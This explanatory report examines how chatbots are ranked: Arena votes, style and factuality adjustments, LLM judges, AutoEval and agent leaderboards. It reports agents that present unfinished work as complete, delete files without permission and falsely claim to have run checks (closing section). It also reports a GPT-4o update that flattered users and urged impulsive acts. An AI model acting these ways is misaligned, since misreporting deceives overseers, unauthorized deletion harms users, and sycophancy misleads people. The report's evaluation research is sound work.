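Arena's voters also respond to the form of an answer, and the site has tried to measure how much. Its ordinary rating model explains each vote by the difference in strength between two models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds the style of the two replies as a further explanation, a method it calls style control:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + w₁ × length gap + w₂ × list gap + w₃ × header gap + w₄ × bold gap

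Each gap is the difference between the two replies divided by their total, then rescaled. A difference of 20 tokens therefore matters much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. A program estimates the strengths and weights that together best fit the votes. If long replies tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length weight accounts for that advantage, so it doesn't raise the models' estimated strengths.

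Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the length gap is measured in standard deviations, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's reply should win 56% of the time, as if its model had a 43-point lead.

The adjustment changed some models' ranks substantially. Each cell below gives the ordinary rank, followed by the rank with style held constant.

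| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini were small versions of larger models, so their fall in the adjusted ranking fits the suspicion that style had been making up for weaker content. But the adjusted ranking doesn't measure correctness. LMSYS points out that explaining each step may make a reply to a reasoning question both longer and better. Holding length constant may then take away credit that the model deserves.

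In a 2025 follow-up, Arena added emoji and tone, using a language model to sort replies into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral replies, which Arena defined as calm and factual, lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat them, 54% to 46%, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them. When Arena held tone and emoji constant as well, Grok-3 fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Again, this doesn't prove that cheerfulness itself wins votes, because better answers may tend to be more cheerful.

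### Checking the facts in Arena's answers

Style is only an indirect sign of bad content, so in July 2026 Arena began checking the content itself. It takes a random sample of votes, extracts each factual claim from the two replies in each vote, and has AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that the claim is true. The reply whose claims have the higher average probability wins the "factuality battle". Visitors to the site can switch on a ranking that weights these results at 25% and the human votes at 75%.

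The first analysis covered more than two million claims. In ordinary text conversations, replies contained about five claims each and 87% of claims were true, so there were roughly two false claims for every three replies. Models that people preferred were slightly more factual, but the relationship was weak. Arena found that people generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest ones were generally more factual. Scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply as the weight on factual accuracy increased.

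This is the best recent evidence that votes don't capture something people would want to know. But the measure is flawed because it averages over claims. A reply with one true claim scores higher than a reply with nineteen true claims out of twenty, although most people would learn more from the second. Arena doesn't penalize a model for making no claims, and relies on human votes to lower the scores of unhelpful replies.

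There is also evidence that voters respond to content and not only to style. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) analyzes about 7,000 votes on answers that models wrote using web search. Its software lists the key facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain and scores each reply against them. Replies with higher nugget scores won significantly more often. Length may explain part of this, since a longer answer has room for more facts.

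### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that people had liked in trials, then withdrew it within days. The company explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. As well as flattering people, the updated model agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

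OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward in reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update went through several kinds of evaluation:

- Offline tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
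- In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users and the tests than to its experts, and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

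The offline tests failed because none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so a model that praised every bad plan could have scored very well. The user trials failed because people enjoy flattery, so it could raise the very numbers OpenAI was using to judge the model. A larger trial would only have measured people's liking for it more precisely. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

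OpenAI responded partly by adding a sycophancy benchmark that it now runs before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. A sycophancy test is useful because a model that people like can still score poorly on it.

The episode doesn't show that users are poor judges in general, because user feedback was one of the reasons OpenAI reversed the release. Over a weekend, many people apparently disliked an update that a smaller group had seemed to like in the trial. OpenAI published no figures from the trial, so it's hard to know how strongly people had preferred the update.

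### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In the same month, a model tuned to please Arena's voters came second on the leaderboard. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick cited an Arena score of 1417, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first took this for the score of the model Meta had released.

Arena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 votes on the experimental version, which showed that it wrote longer replies with more formatting and many emoji. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference.

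In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not expressly forbid customized entries and that Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it routinely tries different versions. It also denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions.

Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and the three kinds of formatting seem to explain a small part of its lead over the released model. Tone and emoji may explain more, since the experimental version also fell when Arena held those constant. Some of its replies may also have been better.

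The released version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked higher on fixed tests than it did with voters. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, places it 15th of 101 models at release on its *Llama 4 Maverick* page. The index and the voters' ranking include different models, so the ranks are only roughly comparable. Still, for someone deciding whether to download Maverick, 15th on the tests was a better guide than the second place voters gave to a version that person couldn't get.

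### Private testing and unequal access

The chat version of Maverick was one of many that Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before the release of Llama 4. The researchers examined records of about two million votes and ran experiments on the site. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena, which published a detailed reply, also has an interest because it is now a business with an annualized run rate of $100 million.

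Part of the dispute is about how much a company gains by luck when it publishes the best of many scores. The researchers simulated this and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions (elsewhere the paper gives 100 points for testing ten). Arena answered that the gain depends on the researchers' assumption about how much the versions vary, and that this assumption was arbitrary. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

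The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap. By those margins, identical models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The paper's point still holds, because a company allowed to pick the higher score can benefit from chance differences like this one.

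Willison was disappointed that Arena's first responses on social media did not address the practice of picking the best of many scores. Arena has since changed its rules. In September 2025 it began marking the score of any model tested before release as ["preliminary" until enough new votes arrive](#). Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that releases a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Companies may still test several private versions.

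New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that voters like best. If a company tries 27 versions and releases the most popular one, that version should keep winning. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. The researchers call it overfitting, meaning the model improves at Arena without improving in general. Which description is right depends on whether voters favor answers that serve people.

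The same question affects the paper's findings on unequal access to data. The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. Most of that difference arises because the paper counts models separately if their developers released only the trained network. Its two categories of open model add up to 38.6%. On either count, two companies received about as much data as all the open models together. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

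To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained a small Cohere model on three mixtures of examples. They then had GPT-4o compare the Cohere model's replies with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena replied that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model's real Arena score would rise as much. This objection is fair, especially because language models used as judges tend to favour long replies. As with Vicuna and the models that imitated ChatGPT's style, the results don't establish what the training achieved. The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, but a defender of votes could answer that the training made the model better at handling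 people's requests, which MMLU doesn't contain.

### Which tasks suit votes and which suit tests

The case for votes is that users know what they asked for and why. For this reason, Chiang and colleagues built Arena on its visitors' prompts and judgments. Arena's team also argues that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, because a chatbot has to communicate well. Reiter (2025) accepts much of this in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*. He considers Arena one of the best leaderboards because it measures things people care about. He also thinks it is more meaningful than multiple-choice tests, but probably easier to game.

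The opposing view is that voters mostly reward answers for seeming good. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users. It bases this on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, whose findings about private testing and data are too narrow to establish that conclusion. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote had been a choice between two replies, random voting would have produced about as much disagreement. Surge's result is therefore hard to reconcile with the evidence that voters favour replies containing more key facts.

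Votes are most trustworthy when the user's taste is the standard, or when the user can see whether the answer works. If a user wants a friendlier letter to their landlord, there is little reason to trust a test that ranks the letters differently than they do. A user who asks for a web page can click its buttons before voting. Votes on code are only partly reliable, because a programmer can see that a program runs but may miss a security flaw.

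Tests deserve more weight when people ask because they don't know the answer. In Arena's fact-checks, models were least accurate on legal and government questions, where few visitors could spot a confident mistake. If one model does better on a sound test of tenancy law and another wins more votes on the same questions, the test is better evidence of which model gives good answers.

Tests can also cover requests that voters never make. At the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so its voters couldn't have seen how Maverick handled a long novel. The Decoder reports that the released Maverick model scored 28.1% on a test of understanding long stories at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

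Neither benchmarks with answer keys nor immediate preference ratings work well for personal advice. Questions such as whether to leave a job or confront a relative rarely have an answer key, and a person's first reaction may be a poor guide to how the advice will turn out. Asking people again weeks later, once they had acted on the advice, would be a better measure.

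## Automatic measures built to predict preferences

Since 2023, researchers have built automatic measures to predict which of two answers a person would choose, which ROUGE and MMLU were not designed to do. Most of these measures use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models.

### How an LLM judge works

To compare two answers, Zheng and colleagues gave the judge a prompt containing the user's question, both answers and instructions. It was told to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' order and length. The judge writes a short explanation, then a machine-readable code for A, B or a tie. Because the judge needs no reference answer, it can also compare responses to open-ended requests, such as letters to a landlord.

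A judge can also score each answer separately from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments when there are many models. For example, 20 models need 20 scores per question, while comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons. However, separate scoring may miss small differences between answers.

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench to test the method. Its 80 two-part questions are split evenly among eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

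### Agreement with people in 2023

The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they describe as experts. These people compared answers from six models, ranging from the base model LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, and GPT-4 judged the same answers. The table shows how often two judges agreed on the first answer in each conversation.

| | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
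| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The top row excludes every comparison that either judge called a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers also counted it as a tie if the verdict changed. Excluding ties removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert, mostly the close ones, so the 85% describes the easier two thirds. The bottom row includes the ties. By a rough calculation from the two rows, when GPT-4 or the expert called a tie, the other did so only about a third of the time.

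GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that it was a better judge. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual experts 90% of the time.

The choice of models also raised the agreement between GPT-4 and people. They agreed on about 70% of decisive verdicts when the two models compared were close in strength, and on nearly all when one was much stronger.

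Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the comparison with 21 newer judges. They prefer to report Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, 85% agreement reportedly amounts to a κ of only about 0.48, but correcting for chance explains less than half of that drop. With ties excluded and chance agreement at 50%, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. Most of the drop seems to come from putting the ties back, since a κ of 0.48 is close to what 66% agreement gives with three possible verdicts.

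### Which faults remain

Newer judges are much better at recognizing correct answers, but they agree with people's preferences about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. Position bias in the table is the difference between 50% and the share of verdicts a judge gave to one position, so 0.192 means that the judge picked the same position about 69% of the time.

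| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench (ties excluded) | Agreement with the correct label, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 |

In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at judging whether answers were correct. Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten maths questions that included wrong answers, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. In one question, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 could work out the total of $280 when asked directly, but when one of the answers said $295, it added 100, 90 and 90 and also got $295. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve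 the problem in a separate conversation and using that solution as a reference reduced them to 3.

The order in which a model judge sees two answers still affects its verdict in 2026. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asking judges to compare the two very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the answers were swapped, and in 30% of cases it chose whichever came first. The test was deliberately hard, and GPT-4's verdicts were consistent 98.8% of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

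In Han and Kim (2026), *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five LLM judges re-judged 4,000 Arena votes. When the order of the answers was swapped, the share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 78.5% for GPT-6 Luna to 89.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found less consistency among four judges that had to choose between two summaries with no option to call a tie. Swapping the summaries changed 24% of verdicts for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. The direction of the bias can also differ from GPT-4's. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders 795 times, and it picked the second position in 794 of those cases.

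Judging each pair of responses in both orders and counting disagreements as ties stops position bias from favouring either model, but it doubles the number of judgments and leaves many close pairs undecided.

**Length and layout** are harder to assess. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011) between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because some of the weakest models in MT-Bench write short answers, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation.

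Rewriting an answer tests more directly whether its form sways an LLM judge. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o often changed its choice after researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists. Changes in length reversed its verdict 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o is an older model, but Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026) reports that Google still warned about length and formatting in its October 2026 guidance.

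Evidence of **self-preference**, an LLM judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, has grown stronger since 2023. That year, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, but the data were too limited to confirm the bias. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to account for real differences in quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own outputs and those of related models. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

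Some of this preference may be justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that strong judges often favour their own answers because those answers are better. The preference was harmful mainly when the judge had itself answered the question wrongly. Not every judge favours models from its own developer. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 underrated Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna strongly overrated them.

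### Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval

Two benchmarks use LLM judges specifically to reproduce Arena's rankings. LMSYS built Arena-Hard from Arena's own prompts. Software grouped about 200,000 of them by topic, a language model rated them on criteria such as complexity and specificity, and LMSYS drew 500 prompts from the topics with the highest ratings. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe how it scores a model:

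1. The model answers all 500 prompts, and the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4.
2. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates the comparison on a five-point scale.
3. It does this in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments per model.
4. A Bradley-Terry model turns the judgments into a score, reported as a win rate against the baseline.

AlpacaEval uses 805 simpler instructions and also compares each model with a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Its first versions rewarded long answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a regression much like Arena's style control, but it adjusts only for length and the instruction. They fitted it to the judge's verdicts, then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rate. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose, its uncorrected win rate against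 its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. For Arena-Hard, Tianle Li and colleagues reported correlations of up to 0.986. These high correlations cover models of very different strength. When Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models, Arena-Hard's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.81. The narrower range of strength could explain the drop, and with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96.

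### Style and substance

Feuer and colleagues investigated what Arena-Hard's judges reward, partly because a fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters had scored higher than GPT-4. They changed the judge's prompt so that it rated each comparison overall and on five qualities. Across models, the overall score had an average correlation over four judges of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

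The correlation with style is hard to interpret because the judge gave all the ratings together. A good overall impression may have raised the style rating instead of the other way round.

Their second experiment is more informative because they took the best-scoring model's answers and applied one change at a time to all of them.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
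| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in an irritating, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A benchmark that lowers a model's score by only 13% when every answer contains a false statement is a poor guide to accuracy. The comparison with sarcasm is less fair, because the false statement changed one point in each answer while the sarcasm affected the whole answer. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to save money. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini matched the correct label on JudgeBench only 68% of the time, so a judge like Gemini 3.1 Pro might well penalize the false statements much more.

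Nobody asked people to choose between the altered and original answers either. They might well have minded the sarcasm more than the errors, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most factual errors in confident replies. If people did mind the sarcasm more, the judge predicted their preferences correctly.

Arena-Hard's judge may still give style even more weight than voters do. Among the eight leading models, Chatbot Arena's scores had correlations of 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, two collections of fixed-answer tests, while Arena-Hard's scores had correlations of 0.51 and 0.40. A heavier weight on style would explain the lower correlations, but eight models are too few to establish the difference.

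### From verdicts to rankings

A common defence of LLM judges is that they can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank models correctly. For instance, if a judge favours long answers from every model, the models' order may hardly change. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges that agree with people at quite different rates can produce rankings that match people's almost equally well.

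Han and Kim registered their hypotheses in advance, then tested this on nine models. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of models each judge ranked in the same order as the human votes.

| Judge | κ with single votes | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 |
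| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 |

The defence holds for only some judges. Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed only weakly with single votes but ranked the models almost as people did. Luna's ranking was only slightly better than a random one, which would put 18 pairs of models in the right order on average.

The low κ values partly reflect the set-up. The researchers kept only votes with a winner, so a judge's call of a tie always counted as a disagreement. Individual votes are also noisy. In a separate Arena study that Han and Kim describe, when twelve judges all chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

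Haiku and Flash-Lite, both small and cheap, predicted the votes better than Anthropic's larger models. Han and Kim warn that this doesn't make the small models' verdicts more correct. The JudgeBench results suggest they are less correct, since Haiku 4.5 matched the correct label 83% of the time and the older Opus 4.6 did so 96% of the time. A judge that notices more errors than voters do will sometimes predict their votes less well.

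A good judge can also need fewer comparisons than people do to find the better model. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models that the votes clearly separated. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably found the winner in 22 of them, while 25 human votes per pair were enough for only 15. But someone without human votes can't tell whether they have a judge like Haiku or one like Luna. Adding a second judge doesn't settle this, because both can make the same mistake, as Haiku and Flash-Lite did on the one pair they got wrong.

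### A model trained on Arena's votes

Arena's own method, AutoEval, relies on training instead of a prompt. Arena introduced it in July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted. It is a reward model, like the one Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, trained on millions of Arena votes. It scores each answer, and the gap between two scores predicts the vote, as the gap between two arena scores does. Because it scores answers separately, their order can't affect the scores. To rate a new model, Arena samples real prompts that other models have already answered, has the new model answer them too, and uses the reward model to predict the votes. It then combines these predicted votes with the human votes for the other models and calculates an arena score in the usual way.

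Arena tested AutoEval by training it on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Arena also reports that AutoEval predicts single votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5.

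Arena's own test of AutoEval is the strongest evidence that a program can predict preferences. A correlation across 40 models hides errors among close rivals, but the head-to-head results show that AutoEval can distinguish models even when the gap between them is only slightly larger than the margins of error in the votes. The test covers only the months just after training. Arena says that people's preferences keep changing, so the reward model needs new votes to stay accurate.

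AutoEval is accurate because it reproduces voters' judgments, including their mistakes. If voters prefer a cheerful answer with a false claim, a reward model that predicts their votes well will score that answer higher too. Companies could also train their models to score well on such a predictor, with the risks that Stiennon and colleagues found when they trained a summarizer too hard against a reward model.

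### Judging agents by what happens in a session

Comparing two answers side by side works less well for agents, which may spend an hour writing files and running programs. In June 2026 Arena opened Agent Mode, where a visitor gives a job to a single agent. Arena ranks the models by what happens next, and its first leaderboard used five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user finally clicks approve or disapprove for the task.
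- **Praise vs. complaint:** whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaints.
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to fix something after a correction.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needs after one of its commands fails.
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. (This doesn't cover inventing the results of a real tool.)

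Arena assigns models to jobs at random, so no model gets easier jobs or more patient users on average. For each signal, a model's effect is the average outcome in its sessions minus the average expected if every model were equally likely to get the job. Arena then averages the model's effects across signals.

Arena revised the signals on 18 November 2026. Four days later, its *Coding Index* (2026) listed task completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability as signals, but not tool hallucination. The index covers 69 model set-ups and about 1.06 million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, though it ranked only seventh on the text board that month. Its median task costs $33.11 and takes an hour, compared with $2.17 and 17 minutes for Gemini 4 Carbon, so the most successful agent may not be the one a user would choose to pay for.

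Arena's help page says that this ranking ["goes far beyond human preference"](#).

Task success, praise and steerability all depend on what users click or write, so someone who can't check the work may approve a job that isn't finished. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and if the user believes them, the task can count as a success.

Even a program that predicted users' approval perfectly would approve the unfinished jobs that users had approved by mistake. In October, Arena added a separate Alignment Index to catch such cases. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the index measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Across 90,000 sessions, Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have made checks.
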